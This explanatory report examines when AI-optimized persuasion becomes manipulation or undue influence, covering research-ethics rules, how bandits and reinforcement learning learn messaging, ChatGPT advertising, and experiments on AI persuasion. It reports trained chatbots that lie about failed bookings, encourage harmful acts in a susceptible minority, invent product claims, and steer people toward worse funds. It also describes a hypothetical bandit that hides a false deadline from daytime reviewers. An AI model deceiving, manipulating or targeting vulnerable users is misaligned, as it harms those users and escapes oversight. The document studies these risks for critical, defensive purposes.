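# Telling legitimate persuasion from undue influence when AI optimizes for sign-ups

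## What do persuasion, manipulation, coercion and undue influence mean?

AI systems now write many of the messages that ask people to subscribe to a service, buy a product or enroll in medical research. Some also choose who sees which message and change the wording as a person replies, hesitates or leaves. Organizations often judge these systems by their conversion rate, the share of people who sign up after seeing a message. Both clearer explanations and pressure can raise that rate. Regulators of medical research call pressure that goes too far "undue influence".

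Two imaginary chatbots illustrate the range of cases. One, on a company's website, sells a fitness app that is free for 30 days and then costs $15 a month until the user cancels. The company set up the chatbot to get as many people as possible to start the free trial. Someone who regrets signing up loses money, about $180 if she forgets to cancel for a year after the trial ends.

The other chatbot invites cancer patients into a first-in-human drug trial. Researchers run such trials mainly to learn what dose people can tolerate and what side effects appear, and nobody knows yet whether the drug works. Standard treatments have already failed for many of the patients, and the hospital wants to fill the trial quickly.

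### The four terms

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means influencing people with honest facts and reasons that they can weigh for themselves. The subscription chatbot persuades when it states the monthly price and the date of the first charge, and tells the visitor, who has just complained about her knees, that the app has exercises for people with bad knees. That last detail may fit nobody else on the site, but mentioning it is still persuasion because it is true, it is relevant to her choice, and she can check it. Advertisers and psychologists often use the word more loosely, for any attempt to change minds.

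Manipulation works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment, without threatening them. Philosophers disagree about what exactly the cases have in common. *Once a clinician, always a clinician* (2016), a review about people who both treat patients and do research on them, gives the example of a researcher who wears a uniform to make patients more likely to consent. The patients learn nothing about the study from the uniform. A countdown clock on the fitness company's page that restarts whenever a visitor reloads it is a similar case.

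The standard definitions of coercion and undue influence come from the *Belmont Report* (1979), by the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The report says coercion occurs when one person intentionally makes "an overt threat of harm" to get another to comply. The *Informed Consent FAQs* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extend this to implicit threats. They give the example of an investigator who tells a patient that she will lose health services she needs unless she joins the study.

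Even a generous offer does not fit that definition. HHS's advisory committee on research protections explained in *Addressing Ethical Concerns Regarding Offers of Payment to Research Participants* (2019) that threatening to withhold money a researcher has already promised would be coercive, but a genuine offer of money to which the person has no prior claim cannot be. Coercion is therefore the easiest of the four to recognize. It is also probably the least common in chatbots built to win sign-ups, because a new visitor who feels threatened can close the window.

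Undue influence is broader and vaguer. The commission described it as the offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture" to obtain compliance. HHS gives the example of an investigator who promises psychology students extra credit for joining her study when they have no other way to earn it. Offering a comparable non-research task as well reduces the risk. Ethicists usually call undue influence through a reward undue inducement, and they disagree about what makes a reward undue.

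Much of the argument about undue influence concerns money, but the words "other overture" make the concept broader. Without them, it would have little relevance to a chatbot that has nothing to give away. HHS accepts that undue influence can occur without a reward. For example, patients may feel obliged to join a study run by their own doctor, and students may feel pressure to join when the rest of the class has. HHS also suggests that reviewers ask whether people may feel rushed or discouraged from seeking advice.

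Something like this happens in cancer research. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (2023), a review of twenty years of literature, found little sign of outright threats, but it did find people in authority urging patients to enroll. One of the works it covered described investigators who exaggerated how well the treatment worked or played down its known toxic effects. A chatbot could do the same without offering people money.

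The categories overlap, even in the founding documents. The commission gave two examples of undue influence, and neither is a reward. One was "manipulating a person's choice" through a close relative who has control over them, so the commission counted some manipulation as undue influence. The other was threatening to withdraw health services to which the person is entitled, which is nearly the same as HHS's current example of coercion. In practice, undue influence is a broad term that includes manipulation and partly overlaps with coercion.

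### A rule without definitions

The *Belmont Report* is a statement of principles, but the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) is the binding US regulation. The government first published the rule in 1991 and significantly revised it in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Under section 46.116, researchers may seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug trials, uses the same phrase in its rule, 21 CFR 50.20, so the requirement would apply to the cancer trial even if a drug company paid for all of it.

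The Common Rule does not define coercion or undue influence. The *Belmont Report* says it is "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins". HHS guidance does not draw a sharp line either, and leaves the judgment to the committees that review research.

Those reviewers do not agree on what the words mean. *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* (Largent, Grady, Miller and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 610 people with an interest in research oversight, most of whom worked in the field. Of these, 91% agreed that threatening people with harm for not participating is coercion. But 65% also agreed that an offer of payment coerces people if it gets them to take part when they otherwise would not, which would make most job offers coercive. And 82% accepted that an offer coerces people if it leaves them feeling they have no reasonable alternative. Yet when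 presented with an unemployed woman who felt that way about a paid malaria vaccine study, only 24% called it coercion.

*The shell game* (2014), a critique of review committees, reports that one committee objected to a brochure about the typical risks and benefits of clinical trials because it considered the word "hope" coercive. Most of the researchers interviewed for *Researchers' views on, and experiences with, the requirement to obtain informed consent* (2020) used "coercion", "pressure" and "influence" interchangeably.

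Using these terms loosely causes problems when reviewing a message designed to persuade. In the survey by Largent and colleagues, 81% agreed that payment is an undue influence if it causes people to participate when they otherwise would not. By that standard, every successful advertisement is improper. HHS's advisory committee took the more defensible view that changing someone's decision does not by itself make an influence undue. The test is whether the influence interferes with how the person decides.

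The wording on undue influence may soon change. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported in September that HHS was preparing a proposed rule that would revisit the concept. In early October, Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, noted that the department had stated its intent to "clarify" undue influence and widen some exemptions from review, but had not provided the full text of a rule. It was therefore not yet clear what the clarification would be.

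### Informed consent and ethics committees

Regulators worry about coercion and undue influence because either one can make a person's consent invalid. Informed consent requires disclosure, understanding and voluntariness.

Disclosure means giving people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. Under the Common Rule, researchers must explain that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and what procedures it involves. They must describe the foreseeable risks, any benefits people can reasonably expect, and any alternative treatment that might be better for the patient. They must also make clear that patients can refuse, or leave at any time, without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to.

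A person can receive every fact without understanding any of them. The Belmont commission warned against presenting information too fast, in a disorganized way, or with too little time for questions, and said researchers need to adapt the presentation to each person's capacities. A chatbot that rewrites a list of side effects in simpler words for a patient who is struggling with it is doing what the commission asked for, so changing a message to suit the reader cannot be wrong in itself.

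The four terms help in judging whether consent is voluntary, meaning that the person agrees without coercion or undue influence. A signature does not prove that consent was voluntary. HHS treats consent as a process that starts with the first approach to a possible participant, including a flyer or an advertisement, and continues until the study ends. On that view, the cancer chatbot's opening message is part of the consent process, even though the patient has not yet seen a form.

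An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Under the Common Rule, an IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. The committee can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the committee has not approved. Among other things, it checks that researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that participants are selected fairly. If participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as children, prisoners and poor people may be, the study must include extra safeguards. The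 committee can also send someone to watch researchers obtain consent.

Nobody does any of this for the fitness app. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that uses its own money to test which sales pitch works best on its own customers usually falls outside the rule.

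### Why research has stricter rules than commerce

Much of the explanation is historical. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came out of the trials of doctors and scientists who had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. The US Public Health Service studied the course of syphilis in 399 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972, as Encyclopedia.com's entry on the *Belmont Report* recounts. The men went without effective treatment long after it had become generally available, because treating them would have interrupted the study. Public disclosure of such abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which created the Belmont commission.

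A further reason, one of principle, is that a research volunteer accepts risk at least partly so that other people can learn something, whereas a customer buys a fitness subscription for her own benefit and can judge fairly soon whether she is getting it. The commission thought that such a volunteer might want to know considerably more about the risks than a patient who simply needs care. HHS warns that when researchers approach people close to the time of treatment, those people may confuse being studied with being treated. A patient in a first-in-human trial also has strong reason to want the drug to be a treatment.

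Scholars disagree about how far the standards for research recruitment should differ from those of commerce. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, attacked a proposal to let researchers use well-known psychological techniques, such as appeals to what others are doing, to raise enrollment among people who are not vulnerable. Merz considered this an affront to voluntariness that would reduce research ethics to the "ethics" of the marketplace. Largent and colleagues were wary of the opposite error, which they called research exceptionalism. They doubted that many reviewers would think a $1,000 speaking fee unduly influenced a bioethicist, and asked why the same reviewers objected when money motivated a research volunteer.

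### What changes when the message adapts

Both sides of that dispute have in mind something fixed that a reviewer can examine. A committee can read a flyer, ask whether $500 is too much for an afternoon of blood tests, and send the flyer back with corrections. Every patient then sees the version that the committee approved. HHS expects researchers to get any later change to the consent process approved before they use it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard.

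In adaptive persuasion, a system changes its message to a person according to that person's data and responses, so there is no single text for everyone, as there is with a flyer. Suppose the cancer chatbot's records show that one patient answers fastest when a message mentions his grandchildren, and that another tends to agree to things late at night. The software then mentions grandchildren to the first and writes to the second late at night. Every sentence may be accurate, and a committee member who read the messages one at a time might approve them all. If there is undue influence here, it lies in how the messages are matched to the patients, and each patient sees only the message she receives, not how it was chosen for her.

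In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service set out for Congress the issues that AI raises for the Common Rule. It covered the use of people's private data to develop AI and the risk that new tools could identify people from supposedly anonymous records, but not recruitment messages. The commission's advice to adapt the presentation still stands, and it was meant to help people understand. A system that adapts the presentation to get people to agree can produce much the same text, and neither the *Belmont Report* nor the Common Rule gives a reviewer a way to tell the two kinds of text apart by reading them.

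## How does a system trained to raise sign-ups learn what to say?

The fitness company records what happens after each message its chatbot sends, and its software sends later visitors more of whatever led to sign-ups. Nobody has to write a theory of persuasion into the chatbot. The cancer trial's chatbot could run on the same software, with enrollment as the goal instead of subscriptions.

### The loop, step by step

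The training loop starts with data about each visitor. The company can store which pages she opened, how long she paused at the price, what she clicked, what she typed to the chatbot, what she bought before and the time of day. Together, these details are *x*. The company also stores the message she saw, *m*, and whether she signed up.

A statistical model uses thousands of such records to estimate P(sign-up | *x*, *m*), the probability that person *x* signs up after seeing message *m*. The model is a formula with adjustable weights. If people who paused at the price signed up unusually often after a message about the free trial, fitting the formula to the records raises the weight on that combination.

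When the next visitor arrives, the software estimates how likely she is to sign up after seeing each message it could send, and picks the message with the highest estimate. If the estimates are 3% for a message about knee exercises, 4% for one that explains the price and 6% for a countdown clock, it shows her the clock.

A system that always chose the message it predicted would get the most sign-ups would never discover that a message it had dropped early was better. Engineers therefore make it try alternatives some of the time, for instance on one visitor in twenty. The software adds the results to its records and refits its prediction formula, so the next visitor meets a slightly different system. Whether a message is true affects the calculation only through its effect on what people do.

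The simplest method is an A/B test. The company shows message A to a random half of its visitors and message B to the other half, counts the sign-ups, and then uses the winner for everybody. Because the split is random, a difference in sign-ups too large to be luck must come from the messages. The test finds which message works best on average, without accounting for differences between readers.

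A contextual bandit chooses a message for each person and keeps learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to divide his coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. "Contextual" means the choice also depends on *x*.

Both methods usually choose from messages that people have already written, but with reinforcement learning, a language model can write new ones. The model produces a text, software gives it a score called a reward (say, 1 for a sign-up and 0 for none), and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model may produce sentences that no employee has ever read.

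A high conversion rate does not prove that a message changed anyone's decision, because a person who arrives determined to join will sign up after almost any message. Marketers therefore also estimate uplift:

uplift(*x*, *m*) = P(sign-up | *x*, *m*) − P(sign-up | *x*, no message)

Uplift is the increase in the sign-up rate that a message causes. If 20 of 1,000 similar visitors would join without a message and 40 join after reading one, the uplift is 4% − 2%, or 2 percentage points. Companies can't observe uplift for a single person, who either sees the message or doesn't, so they withhold the message from a random group and compare sign-up rates. A system that maximizes uplift concentrates on people whose decision a message can change. Some of them lacked a fact, such as whether an exercise app suits people with bad knees, while others give in easily under pressure. Sign-ups from both groups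 count equally toward uplift.

### How a false deadline wins

Suppose the fitness company tries two messages. The informative one states the price, the date of the first charge and what the app contains. The other falsely claims that the free trial offer ends in ten minutes. The invented figures below show how many people sign up and, in brackets, how many keep the subscription.

| Readers | Informative message | False-urgency message |
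|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 (36 kept) | 60 (30 kept) |
| 800 who read by day | 34 (30 kept) | 30 (25 kept) |
| 200 who read late at night | 6 (6 kept) | 30 (5 kept) |

If the system must use one message for everyone and the company rewards it for each sign-up, it chooses the false deadline, which gets 60 sign-ups, over the informative message, which gets 40. If the company rewards it for each sign-up that people keep, it chooses the informative message, because people keep 36 of those sign-ups and only 30 from the false deadline. The readers, messages and software are the same in both cases. People reverse 10% of sign-ups from the informative message and 50% from the false deadline, but a system that counts only sign-ups doesn't use those rates. Rewarding uplift, the increase in sign-ups that a message causes, still favors the false deadline. If 20 people would have joined anyway, the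 false deadline raises sign-ups by 4 percentage points and the informative message by 2.

Nobody at the company needs to intend manipulation. A copywriter, or a language model asked for twenty variations, includes one line about a deadline. The engineer who sets the reward never reads that line. The manager sees a chart showing conversions rising from 4% to 6% and is pleased. Thirty people have canceled, whether or not the line counts as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent.

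The mistake is easy to make because the system records a sign-up within seconds, while a cancellation may not come until the end of the 30-day trial. Software that updates daily will be showing most visitors the false deadline long before then. Kept sign-ups are an imperfect measure too, because they include customers who forgot to cancel.

The pattern is harder to spot when the system chooses a message for each person. A contextual bandit rewarded for sign-ups would send the informative message by day and the false deadline at night, so an employee who checks the website during office hours would usually miss the false deadline. This approach produces 64 sign-ups, more than either message could alone, but 25 of the 30 people who join at night later cancel.

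### Training on clicks, sales and approval

Meta has used real people's clicks to train a model that writes advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The advertiser can select up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favors the ones that perform best. The tool's earlier models learned by imitating curated ads. The research team, all current or former Meta employees, trained a new model on past click rates.

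For this they needed ads that differed only in their wording. Facebook had plenty, because advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. From pairs of such ads, a scoring model learned to predict which text had the higher click rate. The language model then wrote new ads, and training pushed it toward wording that would maximize

predicted click score − β × drift − α × length

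Here drift is how far the model's writing has moved from that of a reference model, and β and α set how heavily drift and length count against an ad. The formula has no term for accuracy. The drift penalty may preserve whatever honesty the reference model's writing had, but the formula doesn't reward a true claim over a false one that draws the same number of clicks.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either the new model or one that had learned only by imitation. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to about 3.3%. That is roughly two extra clicks per thousand views, which Jiang and colleagues consider substantial on a platform that is already highly optimized. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations.

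Meta trained the model on clicks because purchases are so rare that they give a much noisier signal. But someone who clicks may not sign up, or may sign up and later cancel.

The experiment doesn't show whether the ads became less honest. Its main results are about clicks and advertisers' use of the tool. When Jiang and colleagues discuss what else the model should be good at, they mention creativity and following the advertiser's instructions, but not accuracy. Two things also limited the process. An advertiser had to select each text before anyone else saw it, and the training used a single batch of old data. The team proposes repeatedly feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would remove the second limit.

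In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and measured whether the pitches were honest. For each product, another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who each compared two pitches, commented on them and chose one. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning pitches. A variant called text feedback also trained it to predict the customers' comments. A separate AI model then compared the pitches with the original product descriptions and flagged misrepresentation.

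After training with text feedback, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is correct as a ratio but means only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches found misrepresentation rates from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a difference of this size could easily be noise. The 6.3% increase in sales that the abstract pairs with the 14.0% comes from the other training method, and "sales" here means wins in head-to-head comparisons, not purchases.

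The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of a life story. Across two models, two training methods and two sets of customers, misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, in one case from 2.44% to 3.58%. The comparisons share the same untrained models, so they are not independent, but eight increases out of eight would still be surprising if training had no effect.

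Before training, Llama or Qwen might pitch a watch case without mentioning its material, as in the paper's example. After training with text feedback, the pitch included "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. False claims did not always make the pitches more successful. With the first set of customers, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, while its win rate hardly moved.

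To test whether the lessons learned from simulated customers carried over to people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly its win rate with the simulated customers. This result covers all the descriptions together, so it doesn't show how well the misleading ones did. El and Zou also note that training on real customers might turn out differently, because people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

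When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's commercial models, the company's service rejected the job that involved election messages. They found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales.

An older experiment comes closest to the example of the bandit that shows its false deadline only at night. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to earn approval from its users, such as a thumbs-up. Language models played all the users and gave all the ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and it learned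 to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give them that encouragement and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, and the result held even when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Nobody had asked the model to single out vulnerable people, but the researchers rewarded approval, and treating the two groups differently earned the most of it.

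Published tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The team also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

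These models were small and weak by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers had designed the ratings so that harmful replies would score well with some users. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn in training to find a susceptible minority if there is one, but they did not measure how large that minority is among real people. Experiments on human buyers do test how real people respond. In one, Zac and Gal found that shoppers spent more when a chatbot helped them.

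### Learning from one conversation to the next

A sales agent can also adapt without retraining. *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that keeps a written profile of the customer and revises it after every reply. The agent uses the profile to decide whether to ask another question, recommend a product or try to persuade the customer. When it tries to persuade, it picks a strategy from a list to suit that customer.

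In one version, the agent also has a memory. When a customer accepts a product that costs more than her budget, the software saves her profile and the argument that worked. When a similar customer appears later, it retrieves that argument as an example. The loop of recording, choosing and updating is the same, but the software updates stored text instead of the model's weights. With the memory, simulated customers bought over budget more often. Saving the full wording of successful arguments worked better than saving only the type of strategy.

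Kim and colleagues scored persuasion by the share of accepted products that were over the customer's budget. In tests on clothing, again with simulated customers, that share was 85% for the agent with profiles and 63% for the same agent without them. The score counts every over-budget purchase as a success, whether the shopper got tired of saying no or learned that a more expensive coat would last longer.

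### Conversational advertising in late 2026

Companies already run large parts of this loop in everyday products. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The Information put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000 in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which OpenAI published on October 21, reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the service was expanding to 89 countries.

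The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects them by "expected relevance and outcomes". It uses the topic and intent of the current conversation, the text of the ad, the page the ad leads to and, if the user has left personalization on, some information from her other ChatGPT use. Advertisers bid in an auction that considers relevance as well as money. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

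OpenAI's ad campaigns have shifted from views toward clicks and conversions. During the pilot, advertisers could pay only for views. In May, OpenAI let them pay for clicks instead, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Advertisers can now also have a campaign optimized for conversions. By August 31, most campaigns paid per click or aimed for conversions, and ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The system learns about conversions through tools that report what people do on the advertiser's website after they click.

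OpenAI is also working with outside firms to measure uplift through experiments that compare regions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which is based on a company announcement, includes an early result for WeightWatchers, a subscription business. Each new customer credited to ChatGPT ads cost WeightWatchers 15.3% less than its benchmark for paid search. Some of those customers might have joined without the ad, so the figure doesn't measure uplift. It also doesn't show how many stayed.

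OpenAI says that it labels the ads, that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers see totals such as views and clicks but not anyone's chats. It does not show ads to users it believes are under 18. When the test began, it also barred ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Under that rule, the cancer trial could not have advertised beside a patient's question about her tumor.

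The software described so far chooses which ad to show. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), writing in Korean for the news site iNews24, reported that some US advertisers were taking part and that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from the user's other chats. OpenAI was also introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's wording to the conversation. A month earlier, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had described what appeared to be an early version of the agent, which answered questions, recommended products and collected leads (the details of possible customers). A business that records which conversations produce leads has the data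 it needs to start the loop.

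## How far can AI shift people's choices, and do they notice?

In several experiments from 2024 to 2026, a chatbot instructed to promote something changed the choices of at least a third of participants. In the largest of the shopping experiments, most of them did not notice. But nearly all of this research measured which option people picked, what they believed or how they used a small bonus. None of it followed people who signed up for something and then had to keep paying for it.

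### Sign-ups before chatbots

The best-known experiment on sign-ups involved no AI. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns, which are website designs that confuse people or wear them down until they agree. They offered a large sample of Americans a dubious identity-theft protection plan that, much like the fitness app, was free at first and then charged a monthly fee. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% signed up. Mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended, raised that to 25.8%. Aggressive ones, which made people go through more screens to refuse, raised it to 41.9%.

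Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs than well-educated people. Only the aggressive designs made participants angry, so a company could use mild ones to more than double its sign-ups without hearing many complaints. Once dark patterns were in use, the price of the plan had little effect on whether people signed up.

A second experiment tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and making it hard to refuse increased sign-ups the most, while messages urging people to act now did not increase them. The fitness company's false deadline might therefore fail with real visitors, in which case its software would drop it and try something else.

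### Which book people chose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested chatbots on a realistic shopping task. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). In one of the four chatbot groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose a sponsored book and varied how open it was about this.

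Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, toward which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and it counts as zero for anyone who noticed no steering.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
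| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked one. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the effect did not differ significantly among the five models.

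Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models steered people toward sponsored books. The models praised these books lavishly in nearly every conversation, but their treatment of the other books best predicted success. They attached caveats and warnings to the other books far more often than to the sponsored ones, or described them flatly, giving no reason to be interested. Linking a book to tastes the person had mentioned was the only kind of promotion that clearly predicted success. Outright false claims were rare.

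These are correlations, because each model chose its tactics during the conversation. If they are causal, someone who checks only the claims about the promoted product will miss much of the influence. For example, the cancer trial's chatbot could describe the trial at length and give each alternative one dull, accurate line.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet only about 35% of people kept theirs. The share ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the five groups, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had agreed only superficially would have taken the money more often.

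Another explanation is that most participants cannot have cared much which book they picked, since roughly two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to it. A choice that a person doesn't care about is probably easier to change. The conversations also didn't make people more likely to want a book at all, although the researchers had predicted they would. This was a weak test of selling, because the chatbots were told to promote particular books, not to talk anyone out of the dollar. Still, a company that wants sign-ups cares more about whether people take anything than about which item they take.

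The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. The paper calls these effects modest in absolute terms, but a 5-point fall is about one-seventh of the roughly 35% who kept their book in the first place. Losing that share of customers after explaining its sales methods would be a problem for a subscription business. Some of the fall may be a reaction to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

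The experiment doesn't measure harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others, and a reader steered from one popular novel to another may have lost nothing.

### When the promoted choice is worse

To measure harm, an experiment needs a choice with a wrong answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built one out of fund fees. Each participant decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund over six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. For someone who invests *x* units each period, the payout is proportional to

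(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − share taken at the end)

With *x* = 100, A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and B gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better. Below about 67 units, A is better. The ranking stays the same whatever the index does, so no attitude to risk could justify choosing the worse fund.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, and was told to promote one randomly chosen fund but given no list of tactics. When asked a neutral question, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund the adviser had to promote.

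Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot improved people's decisions by almost 24 points when it promoted the better fund and worsened them by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Its instructions differed only in which fund they named.

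Being good at the task gave investors limited protection. Among those for whom B was the better fund, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted A. Some who chose correctly alone may have just been following a rule of thumb, such as avoiding the higher percentage fee. Among investors for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly on their own, but over 74% did when a chatbot promoted A. A rule that kept persuasive chatbots away from financial customers would therefore protect the first group but leave more of the second group in the wrong fund.

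The chatbots clearly outdid the lay advisers in both directions, but the evidence that they outdid professionals is weak. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the worse fund was on offer, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Even so, a cheap model that matches a professional adviser and can talk to any number of customers at once is commercially attractive, whichever fund the bank wants to sell.

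Greubel and colleagues showed that a chatbot can lead people to a choice that is worse for them by any standard, but the stakes were tiny. If the index grew at its average rate, somebody who invested the full amount lost about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund. People choosing a pension might be more careful, or ask somebody else.

### Giving money and taking a trial

Donating resembles signing up in that the person has to give something up. In the last of its four experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average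 gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

Text favors the AI because it can write faster and at greater length than people. In the project's earlier experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A company has no reason to impose such a limit on its own chatbot.

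The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves. If its facts were right, Claude was doing what the fitness chatbot does when it mentions exercises for bad knees, so a large effect doesn't prove that anything improper happened.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on that decision. To sell a subscription, though, the effect only has to last until the customer enters her card details. After that, the company collects $15 a month unless she cancels. A patient persuaded to join a drug trial can withdraw if her enthusiasm fades, but she may already have taken the drug.

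The AI experiment with the outcome closest to a sign-up found no clear effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Another also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

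In the health part, participants compared two invented supplements and could then give up some of their bonus for a trial of three to seven days. Of those who had read the cards, 9.7% took the trial, compared with 9.9% for the model with the hidden goal and 11.0% for the model with manipulative tactics. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The model did much better in the part about investments. Among people who at first preferred the fund it argued against, 62% to 65% switched, compared with 35% of those who read cards. It also got more people to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, about 61% compared with 52%.

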